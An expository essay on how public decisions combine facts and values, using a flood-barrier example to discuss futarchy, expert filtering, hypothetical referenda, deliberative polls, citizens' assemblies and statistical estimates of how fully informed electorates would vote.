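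Levine has served on the boards of several deliberative democracy organisations, but he criticises the approach in *why the deliberative democracy framework doesn't quite work for me*. He thinks other people's opinions are only one source of guidance, along with scientific experiments, legal precedents and prices. He also thinks a society that governed itself through discussion alone would make poor decisions because it would have no price signals.

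For example, when a town asks contractors to bid for a sea wall, the bids depend on what else the contractors could do with their cranes and concrete. If a port 200 miles away is short of cranes this year, the bids go up, and the town learns that cranes are scarce without having heard of the port. Its residents could have discussed the wall for a year without finding this out. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Habermas similarly thinks that markets do work too complex for people to do by consciously acting together.

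Levine regards prices as fallible, like the ideas that come out of a discussion. Some economists of the Austrian School go further than he does and think nobody can make informed decisions without the prices of an unregulated market. Prices also depend on how much money people have. Wealthy homeowners may bid up the price of a contractor whom a poor district needs more urgently, and deciding whether the contractor should go to the highest bidder requires a judgement about fairness.

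The imagined deliberators could receive the relevant prices and measurements along with their other facts, but real people would still have to run the markets and take the measurements first.

### A flood barrier

Most public decisions combine facts and values. For example, suppose a riverside town can build a $30 million flood barrier that would last fifty years and prevent a flood that does $200 million of damage. Let *p* be the chance of such a flood in that time, ignoring the small chance of two floods.

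If a dollar of flood damage mattered exactly as much as a dollar of taxes, the town should build the barrier when *p* × 200 is greater than 30. But the flood would mostly hit poor tenants without insurance, and the residents might think that a dollar lost by a tenant matters more than a dollar in tax from the town as a whole. They can express this with a weight *w*, and build if

*p* × *w* × 200 > 30

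Dividing both sides by 200*w* gives *p* > 0.15/*w*. The town should therefore build when the chance of a flood is above 15% if *w* is 1, or above 7.5% if *w* is 2.

| Chance of a flood | Weighted expected loss if *w* = 1 | Weighted expected loss if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million: don't build | $20 million: don't build |
| 10% | $20 million: don't build | $40 million: build |
| 20% | $40 million: build | $80 million: build |

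Ideal deliberation is well suited to choosing *w*. Residents can hear what it is like to lose an uninsured home, consider what else the taxes could pay for, and decide how much extra weight the tenants' losses deserve. If the chance of a flood is 10%, they need only agree whether *w* is above 1.5. If the chance is 5% or 20%, those who think *w* is 1 and those who think it is 2 will agree about the barrier.

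The residents can't find *p* in the same way. Caring more about the tenants is a reason to accept a lower threshold, but it doesn't make the river any more likely to flood. A hydrologist has to estimate *p* from records of the river, and even she may find it difficult. Suppose there are sixty years of readings, and one from 1953 is twice as high as any other. It may record an exceptional flood, or the gauge may have jammed. Without that reading, she estimates a 1 in 500 chance of a serious flood each year, or about 10% over fifty years. Including it raises her estimate to 1 in 250, or about 18% over fifty years.

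### Citizens choose the aims

The example suggests a division of labour in which the public supplies *w* and experts supply *p*. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed a similar division for whole democracies. In his chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), he argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" so long as they choose the basic aims of their society, meaning everything people value for its own sake and the trade-offs between those things. Parties put together packages of aims, citizens vote for the package they prefer, and legislators negotiate a compromise. Legislators, officials and experts then look for ways to achieve those aims.

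He divides the work this way because people come to understand values and their own interests by living their lives, whereas working out the effects of a tax is a full-time job. Citizens already have jobs, and he thinks they are entitled to some free time. He also thinks the choice of aims is more likely than a scientific theory to reflect the interests of one part of society, so it matters more that everyone has an equal say in choosing aims.

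Politicians may ignore the experts. The political theorists Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón think this already happens on a large scale, citing the popularity of minimum wages and trade barriers. Christiano replies that economists disagree about both. He also describes how expert knowledge can reach people who do not fully understand it. An economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who knows less economics but more about government. The analyst explains what she has understood to a politician or a journalist, who explains some of it to the public. Each step loses detail, but people along the chain can warn others if a policy has no serious support. Rival parties also employ their own experts, who have a strong incentive to look for each other's mistakes.

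Expert opinion therefore works as a filter in Christiano's account. It excludes theories that hardly any specialists accept, and politicians may choose among the rest even if they cannot say why one is better than another. This sensibly excludes an amateur who claims that the river will never flood. But if respected hydrologists disagree about the 1953 reading, estimates of 10% and 18% will both pass. A town that has chosen a *w* of 1 would build a barrier if it used the second estimate but not if it used the first. A mayor who is free to pick either estimate can then decide herself whether to build the barrier, although the residents have chosen the aim.

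Christiano says this kind of arbitrariness limits how closely policy can follow the evidence. His account describes how a democracy could work, and he says the evidence that it can work this way is still incomplete. In his account, citizens choose aims and should judge whether the government is pursuing them. They can also suggest problems for experts to study or notice facts that a theory fails to explain.

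The division is harder to maintain in real elections. According to a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Christiano does not think voters know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one. Free trade is a means to prosperity and other aims, so on his account it is a matter for specialists. But candidates often campaign on means, and someone who votes for the protectionist may be voting for the candidate's values, economic views or both.

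### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would leave the choice of values to democracy but replace the experts' role with a betting market. He calls this system "futarchy" in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2000). Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee how it is calculated after the fact. Anyone could bet on how a proposed policy would affect it. If market prices clearly indicated that the policy would raise expected welfare, the policy would become law. Hanson explained on the Clearer Thinking podcast that he wants to change how democracy collects information, which he thinks it does badly, but not how it judges values.

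A town could use a small version of his scheme to decide whether to build the barrier. Its council defines a welfare index from 0 to 1 in which losses to poor tenants count double. It then opens two markets in an asset that will later pay the value of the index in dollars. All trades in the first market are cancelled if the town does not build the barrier, and all trades in the second are cancelled if it does.

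Suppose the asset costs 62 cents in the first market. A trader who thinks the index will reach 0.65 if the town builds the barrier has a reason to buy. If the town builds it and she is right, she makes 3 cents on each asset. If the town doesn't build it, she gets her money back. So she only needs to think about what will happen if there is a barrier. If the price in the second market settles at 60 cents, the traders collectively expect the town to be better off with the barrier, and the town builds it.

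In this version the council has chosen *w* by making the tenants' losses count double, and *p* affects the prices through the traders' beliefs. Hanson suggests other formulas for a whole country, including one that adds up the square roots of different groups' incomes. If a poor group's income rises from 100 to 121, its square root goes up by 1. The same rise for a rich group with an income of 10,000 adds only about 0.1. Choosing the square root is therefore a decision to give more weight to gains by the poor.

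Some evidence suggests that betting markets are good at collecting information. Hanson reports that they came closer to the results of American presidential elections than major national polls did in 451 of 596 comparisons. They also beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. He acknowledges that no study he knew of had directly compared such markets with academic institutions. A town would want that comparison before relying on traders instead of its hydrologists. Traders can, however, read what hydrologists write and make money by working out which hydrologists are right.

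The comparisons also involve bets that pay out fairly soon, such as bets on an election with a known date, whereas a bet about the barrier might not pay out for decades. Hanson notes that risk and delay discourage speculators from correcting mistakes in prices. A trader who knows that the flood risk is higher than the market price implies may still prefer to invest her money elsewhere than tie it up for fifty years.

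A price that depends on a decision can also mislead people about the decision's effects. Suppose traders suspect that the council will build the barrier only if it learns of some new danger upstream. They will expect the town to do worse when the council builds, even if the barrier helps in every such case. Hanson's rule reduces this problem by having the prices determine the decision, but the problem can return if officials can override the market or if traders expect new information before the decision.

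Hanson wants people to test futarchy first in companies and government agencies. He does not claim that it would probably succeed, and he compares himself to an engineer who will work on an idea with a 5% chance of success if the payoff would be thirty times the cost of trying.

### Can anyone separate the facts from the values?

The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because he doubts values and beliefs are so easy to separate. Philosophers of science have raised a similar objection that also applies to Christiano's proposal.

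The barrier example illustrates Rudner's argument that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose the mayor asks the hydrologist for a yes or no on whether the river is dangerous, instead of a probability. If she says yes whenever *p* is above 15%, she has in effect set *w* at 1, and lowering the threshold to 7.5% would set it at 2. By choosing the threshold, she makes the residents' decision for them, even though her answer sounds like a finding about the river.

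The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. The hydrologist can say that the chance of a flood is 10% and let the town decide what to do. This would be better than telling the mayor that the river is safe. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough.

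In 2000, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. She pointed out that scientists' choices of method and interpretations of ambiguous data also affect which errors they are likely to make. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about which of the same slides of liver tissue showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as tumours is less likely to miss a danger but more likely to raise a false alarm.

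The hydrologist faces the same choice with the 1953 reading. Including it risks persuading the town to waste $30 million, and leaving it out risks leaving the tenants unprotected. For a choice this important, she can and should report both estimates and explain the difference. But she can't do this for every choice, because there may be hundreds and most will seem too small to mention.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can split "cruel" into a neutral description and a separate judgement, because a person who didn't understand why cruelty was bad wouldn't know which new cases the word applied to. A historian who writes that a ruler's cruelty provoked a rebellion is describing the ruler and explaining the rebellion, but she is also condemning him.

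"Damage" may be a similar word. Somebody had to decide what to include in the figure of $200 million for the flood. Repairs to houses are easy to price. An old cemetery that the water would wash away might have almost no market value, although the families who use it would regard its loss as one of the worst effects of the flood. If the water turned a golf course back into marsh, the golfers would call that damage and some birdwatchers would not. The $200 million therefore already includes part of the value judgement before anyone chooses *w*. Similarly, somebody has to decide what counts as welfare before anyone can bet on Hanson's welfare measure.

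These arguments make it implausible that citizens could settle all the values first and then hand a purely factual problem to experts or traders. They don't show that facts and values are the same, or that a vote could settle the height of a river. Putnam himself accepted distinguishing facts from values where it was useful, but objected to treating the distinction as an absolute division.

Douglas also distinguishes two ways values can influence a scientist. The hydrologist may reasonably ask for less evidence before warning people about a flood that would make hundreds of them homeless, but she must not count that harm as evidence that the flood will happen. Similarly, the number of tenants now living by the river has no bearing on whether the gauge jammed in 1953.

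The remaining separation is therefore mostly between kinds of reason. Experts and the public can still do different work, but they have to keep talking to each other. The residents can't sensibly choose a weight until someone tells them what a flood would do, and the hydrologist can't know how to handle doubtful readings until she knows which mistakes the residents most want to avoid.

The residents could also give a conditional answer. If they settled on a *w* of 2 in an ideal deliberation, they could conclude that the town should build the barrier if the chance of a flood is above 7.5%, without knowing what the chance is. They might add that the hydrologist should include any reading she can't show to be faulty, since they would rather waste money than leave the tenants in danger. If she later found a repair log showing that the gauge had jammed in 1953, she could drop the reading without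 asking them to vote again. Her estimate would fall from about 18% to about 10%, but the town should still build the barrier.

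## What can be learned by asking people to vote hypothetically or after deliberation?

The town could use an ideal verdict on how much its tenants' losses should count only if somebody could find out what it would be. In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues that nobody can find out the ideal verdict Kitcher cares about most, which is how to divide up scientific research.

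Some ideals describe a procedure that people can follow. If you think the winner of a free and fair election should govern, you can hold the fairest election you can and accept the result. Kitcher's ideal, by contrast, is the research that his ideal conversation would have chosen, and he thinks staging that conversation with real people would probably be a very bad idea. A ministry can't tell how close it has come to this ideal unless it knows what the conversation would have chosen.

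Rawls had an easier task than Kitcher. The veil of ignorance removes the differences between Rawls's deliberators, and they pick from a short list of principles, yet philosophers still disagree about what they would pick. Kitcher's deliberators speak for everybody in the world, including people not yet born, and must list every research project and decide how much support each one gets.

Earlier critics had also complained that Kitcher's ideal was too remote to guide policy. He replied that they were confusing an ideal with the means of approaching it, and that without some idea of the goal, attempts to improve things would be "leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi accepts this distinction but thinks it doesn't help Kitcher, because nobody has identified the goal. He also cites Amartya Sen's point that people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection would look like.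 For example, they can know that reducing discrimination against women makes a society more just without being able to describe a perfectly just society.

Kitcher claims that ideal deliberators would adopt a "fair-share" principle for medicine, on which each disease gets research in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy it is to make progress. Suppose a ministry has $100 million for two diseases, one causing 80% of the suffering and the other 20%. The fair-share principle gives them $80 million and $20 million. But if the second disease mostly affects the very poor, the deliberators might give it more than $20 million. Or they might split the money evenly because they think both groups of patients have an equal claim on researchers' efforts. Larroulet Philippi sees no way to tell from Kitcher's description of the procedure which of these principles the deliberators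 would choose. Even if they chose fair shares, that principle would not help them compare medicine with cosmology, which does not aim to reduce suffering.

He also doubts that a real group of citizens could stand in for the ideal one. Such a group could not represent every interest in the world or understand every line of research, and its members would not be dedicated to promoting one another's wishes.

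His argument is convincing about a complete research agenda, but evidence can be useful without settling a question. Suppose the health minister gives a real group a weekend with experts, and it votes to move money to the second disease. How much she can learn from this vote about the ideal verdict depends on how often real groups vote for a move that ideal deliberators would reject. She can't check this the way a weather forecaster checks old forecasts against the weather that followed, because nobody has a record of past ideal verdicts, so she has to judge the group by how it reached its answer.

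### Why economists hold pretend votes

Ballots with imaginary stakes have one advantage here, which is that researchers can sometimes check them against a real vote.

Environmental economists use hypothetical referenda to value things that have no market price. This method is called contingent valuation. For example, a survey might ask three groups of households whether they would vote for a clean-up that cost each household $10, $30 or $60. If 70% say yes at $10, 50% at $30 and 20% at $60, the clean-up is worth about $30 to the median household. In 1993, an expert panel that included Kenneth Arrow recommended yes-or-no votes with randomly assigned costs.

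Researchers ask people how they would vote because people have more reason to mislead when asked other questions. Suppose the clean-up is worth $50 to you. If donations are voluntary, you may give nothing and hope your neighbours pay, which economists call free-riding. If a survey asks how much the clean-up is worth to you, and you don't expect to pay the amount you name, you may say $500 to make sure it happens. But if everybody has to pay $30 when a majority votes yes, and nothing otherwise, you can't do better than vote yes. Economists call such a vote incentive compatible, meaning that telling the truth is in each person's interest.

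That argument assumes the vote is real. To find out what happens when it isn't, Cummings and colleagues held a vote that Taylor later repeated with her students, on whether everyone in a group would pay $10 towards copies of the Albuquerque well guide. According to Taylor, the share voting yes was 18.2 percentage points higher when the money was imaginary.

### Two objections to the experiment

Taylor thought free-riding might explain the gap. When Cummings and colleagues ran their experiment, the guide was still in preparation, so a student who wanted families to have it could vote no and hope that somebody else would pay. That would reduce yes votes only when the money was real. By the time of Taylor's experiment, the centre had stopped distributing the guide, although several hundred families still had no copy. It agreed to send out exactly as many copies as each group paid for, so a student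 who voted no could not expect anybody else to pay.

The gap in her experiment was 17.9 points, almost the same as before. She also analysed 531 votes together, allowing for differences such as age and income. Having to pay real money lowered the probability of a yes vote by about 21 points. Removing the opportunity to free-ride changed it by only about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Free-riding therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

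In 1999, Tim Haab, Ju-Chin Huang and John Whitehead objected that people may answer more erratically when nothing is at stake, and that erratic answers can raise the number of yes votes even if nobody values the guide more highly. Suppose the guide is worth $7 to the average student and costs $10. If students' valuations have a standard deviation of $3, about 16% will vote yes. If carelessness increases the standard deviation to $12, about 40% will, although the average is still $7. Haab and his co-authors argued that, after correcting for unequal variation, the data no longer showed that hypothetical votes differed from real ones.

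Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2006), in *Should We Trust Hypothetical Referenda?*, reply that this correction was flawed. They think the data support the original conclusion unless there is reason to believe that answers vary much more when the money is imaginary. Taylor's result also fits the objection poorly, because carelessness of this kind pushes the yes share towards 50%, and hers rose from about 40% with real money to 58% with imaginary money. But the hypothetical groups had only 77 students, so the true share with imaginary money could have been 50% or slightly less.

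For some purposes, the cause of the gap doesn't matter. Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2010), in *Scale factors and hypothetical referenda*, say that when researchers use such results to interpret other hypothetical votes, the uncorrected difference is sometimes what matters. A mayor who wants to know whether a tax will pass has to allow for the extra yes votes, whether they come from generosity or carelessness.

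Making people take the question more seriously may help. *Referenda Under Oath* (2016) again reported that people voted differently when the stakes were imaginary. Those who signed a solemn oath were significantly less likely to vote for the public good in a hypothetical ballot.

### When a survey answer has consequences

Many surveys can influence a decision without settling it. A council, for example, may ask residents about a new tax before deciding whether to propose one. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, argue that economists should sort survey questions by whether respondents think their answers could affect something they care about. If they do, the question is "consequential", and economic theory can predict how they will answer. If they think nobody will act on the survey, the theory makes no prediction, because every answer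 is equally good for them.

Respondents do best to answer a consequential yes-or-no question truthfully if the authority can make everyone pay, only one project is on offer, and more yes answers make the project more likely. A resident who wants the park at the stated price then has good reason to say yes. If she suspects that a no vote would bring a cheaper park next year, she may say no to a park she wants. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, add that she may also not believe the stated price. If the survey says $30 and she expects the council to charge $60, her honest no shows that she doesn't want the park at $60, but not whether she would want it at $30.

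Experimenters can test part of this theory by setting what a yes vote is worth to each person. In one such experiment, if the vote passed, everybody paid $5 and received a sum they had been told privately beforehand. Someone due to receive $8 should vote yes, and someone due to receive $3 should vote no. Across four such studies, Poe and Vossler count 556 of 603 votes (92%) that matched the voter's financial interest. Most of the mistakes involved small sums, but a group of students in Northern Ireland often voted against their interest even with $2 at stake, for unexplained reasons.

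These people knew exactly what they would gain. With a real public good, people have to work out what it is worth to them, and they may do so less carefully when they won't have to pay. Some researchers therefore asked visitors at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, to vote on whether everyone in the room should pay for ticket stubs from a famous American football game. Vossler and Watson, in *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, say that experiments like this typically find no bias, as long as people think their votes may have consequences.

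Rheinberger and Schläpfer accept the mathematical proof that a single yes-or-no choice can be incentive compatible. But they doubt that the proof applies to surveys that randomly assign different costs to different people, the design the 1993 panel recommended.

### Comparing surveys with real referendums

The most direct check is to survey people about a measure that their town later votes on. Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003), in *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, did this in Corvallis, Oregon, where residents voted on higher property taxes to improve the riverfront. They surveyed people before the vote and used only the answers of those who went on to vote. The survey matched the outcome, and the survey and voting data gave statistically indistinguishable estimates of what the project was worth to people.

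The comparison for another Corvallis vote, on money for open space, was less reassuring. Vossler, Kerkvliet and colleagues, in *Externally validating contingent valuation*, found that the survey closely matched the result only if they counted undecided respondents as voting no. That may be a sensible guess about voters who aren't sure they want to pay a tax, but a researcher who chose how to count them after seeing the election result could make many surveys look accurate. Vossler and Kerkvliet matched the riverfront vote without counting most undecided respondents as no, and they thought that counting them that way might have been wrong for their data.

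In *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, Johnston (2006) surveyed a large part of a community before anyone had scheduled or announced a referendum. The survey and the later ballot described the same project with the same information, and he did not need to reinterpret any answers. He found no statistical evidence that people answered differently because the survey was hypothetical.

The clearest evidence that the expected consequences matter comes from Middleborough, Massachusetts. In November 2010, 53.5% of voters there approved a property-tax increase for open space, recreation and the protection of their water supply. Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, had surveyed people about the same proposal beforehand, when most of them did not know a referendum was coming. The survey also asked how far respondents expected the town to take it into account,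 on a scale from 1 ("not taken into account") to 5.

| Who answered | Number | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the survey | 478 | 50.7% |
| Those who thought it might count | 370 | 57.4% |
| Those who thought it would not count | 91 | 25.6% |
| Voters in the actual referendum | 8,166 | 53.5% |

People who thought the survey would be ignored were much less willing to pay, whereas Taylor's students were more willing when the money was imaginary. So a researcher cannot correct a hypothetical ballot just by subtracting 18 points. The 57.4% is also slightly above the real result, but the difference could be due to chance.

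The two groups in Middleborough may have differed in other ways. A resident who distrusts the council may expect it to ignore her and also not want to give it money. Vossler and Watson checked for hidden differences of this kind and found no significant sign of them, but the check could easily have missed them in a group of 91.

These comparisons are encouraging for predicting referendums but less helpful for discovering an ideal verdict, because real voters can be mistaken too. *Cost Misperception and Voting for Public Goods* (2024) used exit polls in New England to examine whether voters had an accurate idea of what ballot measures would cost them. If voters think a $60 tax will cost them $20, a survey that predicts their votes perfectly will also reproduce their mistake. To learn what they would choose if better informed, researchers have to inform them before asking.

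### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin designed the deliberative poll for this purpose. The organisers normally follow these steps:

1. They draw a random sample of the public and ask its members for their opinions.
2. They invite people from the sample to a weekend event, and usually cover their travel and pay them for their time.
3. They send those who accept a booklet setting out the main options with arguments for and against each. An advisory group that includes people from opposing sides checks it first.
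4. At the event, they assign participants at random to small groups. A moderator tries to make sure that everyone gets to speak and that nobody dominates.
5. Each group agrees on questions, which it puts to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
6. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private.

Unlike a jury, the groups do not have to reach a verdict, so people have one less reason to give in to the majority. Somebody who still disagrees at the end can say so on the questionnaire without holding anybody up. In better-designed polls, the organisers also question a control group that doesn't attend. If a terrorist attack or an election debate changes everybody's opinion that weekend, the control group's opinions should change too.

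The first British poll took place in Manchester in 1994, on crime. Researchers interviewed 869 people, and 301 of them came for the weekend. The share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% before the weekend to 38% afterwards, but participants did not become more lenient about everything.

In 2009, shortly before the elections to the European Parliament, 348 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union met in Brussels to discuss immigration and climate change through interpreters. A control group answered the same questions at home. Participants became more favourable to immigrants and more inclined to vote for Green parties than the control group. The control group makes it unlikely that the election campaign alone caused these changes, but it does not show which part of the experience did. The participants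 had read a booklet, talked to strangers from other countries, listened to politicians, and perhaps paid more attention to the news because they knew the event was coming.

Cynthia Farrar and her colleagues separated some of these influences in the 2002 New Haven poll on the airport and tax sharing. Everyone received the same invitation and booklet, and the researchers randomly chose which issue each group discussed first, so any difference between the groups halfway through the weekend was probably due to discussion at the event. The difference was substantial on tax sharing, which few people had thought about before, but slight on the airport, which residents had argued about for years.

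This is good evidence that discussion can change opinions beyond what people learn at home. It also suggests that a deliberative poll will change little on a question that has already dominated the news. America in One Room, a poll held in Texas in September 2019, is a partial exception. Just over 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and a control group of several hundred answered the same questions. Among Republicans, support for making illegal immigrants leave the country before they could apply to come legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The savings bond was probably new to many participants, and people can have strong feelings about immigration without having considered how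 a particular policy would work.

Polls can be larger when they are held online. In 2022 Meta commissioned one on bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,000 participants from 32 countries. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how participants' views changed, but it doesn't remove the effect of a misleading booklet.

### Would the rest of the public change in the same way?

Fishkin argues, roughly, that because the participants resembled the public before the weekend, the public would have resembled the participants after it if everybody had had the same experience. But the people who attend are not quite a random sample. In Manchester, 568 of the 869 people interviewed did not attend. Researchers can compare the two groups on age, education and initial opinions, and can correct for some differences. But they can't easily tell whether those who came were also readier to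 change their minds, as people willing to give up a weekend to hear others' views on crime may be.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people attend a poll on the flood barrier, and support for it among them rises from 40% to 60%. If the other 700 also started at 40% and would have changed just as much, an informed public would favour the barrier by 60 to 40. If they would have changed only half as much, their support would reach 50%, and support among all 1,000 would be 53%. If they would not have changed at all, overall support would be 46%, and the barrier would lose. We can't tell these cases apart from the initial survey, because the two groups began with the same opinions in each case.

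The organisers also choose the briefing material. An advisory group can catch false claims and missing arguments, but it still has to decide which options to include. If the booklet for the town compares a $30 million barrier with doing nothing, participants may choose the barrier. If it also describes moving the tenants to higher ground for $20 million, they may prefer that. Both booklets could be accurate and fair to everything they mention. Participants can raise an option themselves, but they are less likely to on a subject they first heard about a month ago.

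A weekend is also short, so people may adopt whatever the most impressive speaker said on Sunday morning before anyone has had time to check it. In the town's vote on pumping, the hydrologist needed two days to refute the company's engineer. Some changes do seem to last. When researchers questioned participants in America in One Room about a year later, they found that the participants had voted differently from the control group. But people can remember a mistake for a long time, so a lasting change is not necessarily well informed.

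### Group pressure

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two main reasons for group polarisation. When most of a group already leans one way, most of the arguments members hear will favour that side. Members also want the others to think well of them, so they adjust their positions to fit in or to stand out slightly in the approved direction.

In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested how discussion changes political opinions in Colorado. Small groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex partnerships. Afterward, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even when members gave their opinions anonymously. Members of each group also disagreed less than before.

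Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups, which were chosen to be like-minded, had no balanced briefing or opposing experts, and had to try to reach a group decision. If small groups in deliberative polls also polarised, the results would reflect who sat together more than what people had learned. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues looked for polarisation in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They found no general tendency for groups to move towards the extreme they were already closer to, and only a slight tendency for members' views to become more alike. Nor did groups routinely move towards the initial views of their more privileged members.

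Fishkin invented the method he was testing, so independent studies are desirable. The results are still what Sunstein's explanation would predict for mixed groups, since their members hear arguments from both sides and can't win everybody's approval by moving in one direction. But the results don't rule out pressure that affects all the groups alike, because comparing the groups would not reveal it. For example, every group might become more moderate if participants sense that the organisers hope for mutual understanding.

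### Citizens' assemblies and later referendums

Some governments have asked a citizens' assembly to consider a proposal before putting it to a referendum. An assembly usually meets for longer than a deliberative poll, often over several months, and votes on a recommendation. Its members have normally learned much more about the proposal than most of the people who vote in the referendum.

| Question | Assembly | Referendum |
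|---|---|---|
| Ireland: allow same-sex marriage | 79% in favour (2013) | 62% in favour (2015) |
| Ireland: lower the minimum age for presidents | 50% in favour, 47% against (2013) | 27% in favour (2015) |
| Ireland: abortion | 64% for access without restriction as to reasons (2017) | 66% for removing the constitutional ban (2018) |
| British Columbia: new voting system | 95% in favour (2004) | 58% in favour (2005), 39% in favour (2009) |

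The two votes on abortion had almost identical results but were on different questions. A voter could want parliament to decide the law on abortion and still oppose unrestricted access. Politicians made up a third of the Irish body that considered marriage and the minimum age for presidential candidates, so its votes were not only those of ordinary citizens.

Even a perfect match between an assembly's votes and referendum results would be weak evidence that the assembly had discovered what informed voters want. Opinion polls had shown that most of the Irish public supported same-sex marriage before the assembly considered it, so an assembly that had learned nothing might have voted the same way. A mismatch doesn't show that an assembly was wrong, either. Most Irish voters had probably given little thought to the age of their presidents, and after a weekend of discussion they might have changed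 their minds or found the assembly's reasons unconvincing.

The 160 members of British Columbia's citizens' assembly spent most of 2004 studying voting systems and voted 146 to 7 to replace the existing one. The following year, 57.7% of voters supported the change, short of the 60% the government required. When the province voted on the proposed system again in 2009, only 39% supported it, though the assembly hadn't met again or changed its recommendation. Voters may have learned about faults in the system that the assembly had missed, or they may have forgotten the assembly and its reasons for recommending the change, and it is hard to tell which.

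## Can a statistical or language model predict the informed vote?

A deliberative poll informs people and then measures what they think. Some political scientists try to estimate the informed vote without informing anyone first. They compare how people who already know a lot about politics vote with how people who know very little vote, and use the difference to estimate how everybody would vote if they all knew a lot. More recently, computer scientists have used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to simulate the citizens.

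*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) proposes letting a statistical model decide elections. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers this to deliberative polling because a weekend is too short to become well informed. Somebody who has followed politics for twenty years knows more facts than a newcomer and is also better at judging new ones, a skill the newcomer won't gain from a booklet and two days of discussion.

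### The statistical method in four steps

1. Researchers survey people about their votes and their circumstances, such as age, income and education. They also give them a short quiz, which might ask what job a named politician holds or which party has a majority.
2. They fit a model that estimates a person's chance of voting yes from her quiz score and her circumstances.
3. They set everybody's quiz score to the maximum and leave everything else about them unchanged.
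4. They use the model to recompute each person's chance of voting yes, and average the results.

The information effect is the difference between this average and the support people reported. Suppose an electorate of 100 people has two groups, such as homeowners and tenants.

| | Voters | Share voting yes | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, informed | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Group 1, uninformed | 30 | 50% | 15 |
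| Group 2, informed | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Group 2, uninformed | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Everyone | 100 | 43% | 43 |

Reported support is 43%. If everyone in group 1 voted like that group's informed members, 36 of its 60 people (60%) would vote yes. If everyone in group 2 voted like that group's informed members, 16 of its 40 people (40%) would vote yes. Simulated informed support is therefore 52%, so the information effect is 9 points, enough to change the result from a defeat to a win.

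The simulation predicts a 52% yes vote because it weights each group by its share of the electorate. Counting only the informed voters would be simpler, and would give 55% (22 of 40). But that count gives too much weight to group 1, which likes the proposal more and makes up three-quarters of the informed voters but only 60% of the electorate.

With two groups, a table is enough. Real surveys record so many characteristics that few respondents share all of them, so researchers normally use logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic from the whole sample. In the example, let *K* be 1 for an informed voter and 0 for an uninformed one, let *G* be 1 for group 2 and 0 for group 1, and let *p* be the chance of a yes vote. The model is

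log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bK* + *cG* + *dKG*

The values that fit the table are *a* = 0, *b* = 0.405, *c* = −1.386 and *d* = 0.575. The last term lets knowledge have a larger effect in group 2 than in group 1. For an uninformed voter in group 2, changing *K* from 0 to 1 raises the right-hand side from −1.386 to about −0.41, which raises *p* from 20% to 40%.

### How far informed opinion differs

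The political scientist Scott Althaus did much of the early work with this method. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), he applied it to policy questions from two large American election surveys. He concluded that the public can look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus's later book found that full information would change collective opinion by 6.5 percentage points on the average question, and an individual's chance of holding an opinion by 12.8 points. The collective figure is smaller because people move in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel out. If 50 people become 20 points more likely to support a policy and another 50 become 10 points less likely, the average person moves 15 points but total support rises by only 5.

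Better-informed Americans in these simulations were less conservative on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on morality and the limits of government. In elections, the effects have often been too small to change the winner. The political scientist Larry Bartels simulated six American presidential elections and found that incumbents did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, though the same candidate would have won each time. Similar studies found that fully informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

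### Five estimates for one referendum

The 2016 British referendum on EU membership was close enough for a small effect of knowledge to matter. In 2017 the British Election Study asked 2,194 people how they had voted and gave them six knowledge questions. Ahlstrom-Vij fitted a model to the 1,467 people with complete answers. Remain had 49.4% support among them, and the model predicted 54.5% if they had been informed.

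When he stopped holding people's party and union membership fixed in the model, estimated informed support for Remain was 55.7%. When he held those fixed and also held authoritarianism fixed, meaning roughly how much people value obedience and conformity, it was 51.9%.

Ahlstrom-Vij later reanalysed the survey with a co-author, using a different method. They counted people as informed only if they had answered all six questions correctly, as 26% had, and weighted the sample to make informed and uninformed people more alike in age, gender, income and education. They estimated that informed support for Leave would have been 42.2% if party loyalty stayed fixed and 41.3% if it didn't, compared with the official result of 51.9%.

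| Model | Attitudes and loyalties held fixed | Informed support for Remain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Party, union, authoritarianism | 51.9% |
| Earlier | Party, union | 54.5% |
| Earlier | None | 55.7% |
| Later | Party | 57.8% |
| Later | None | 58.7% |

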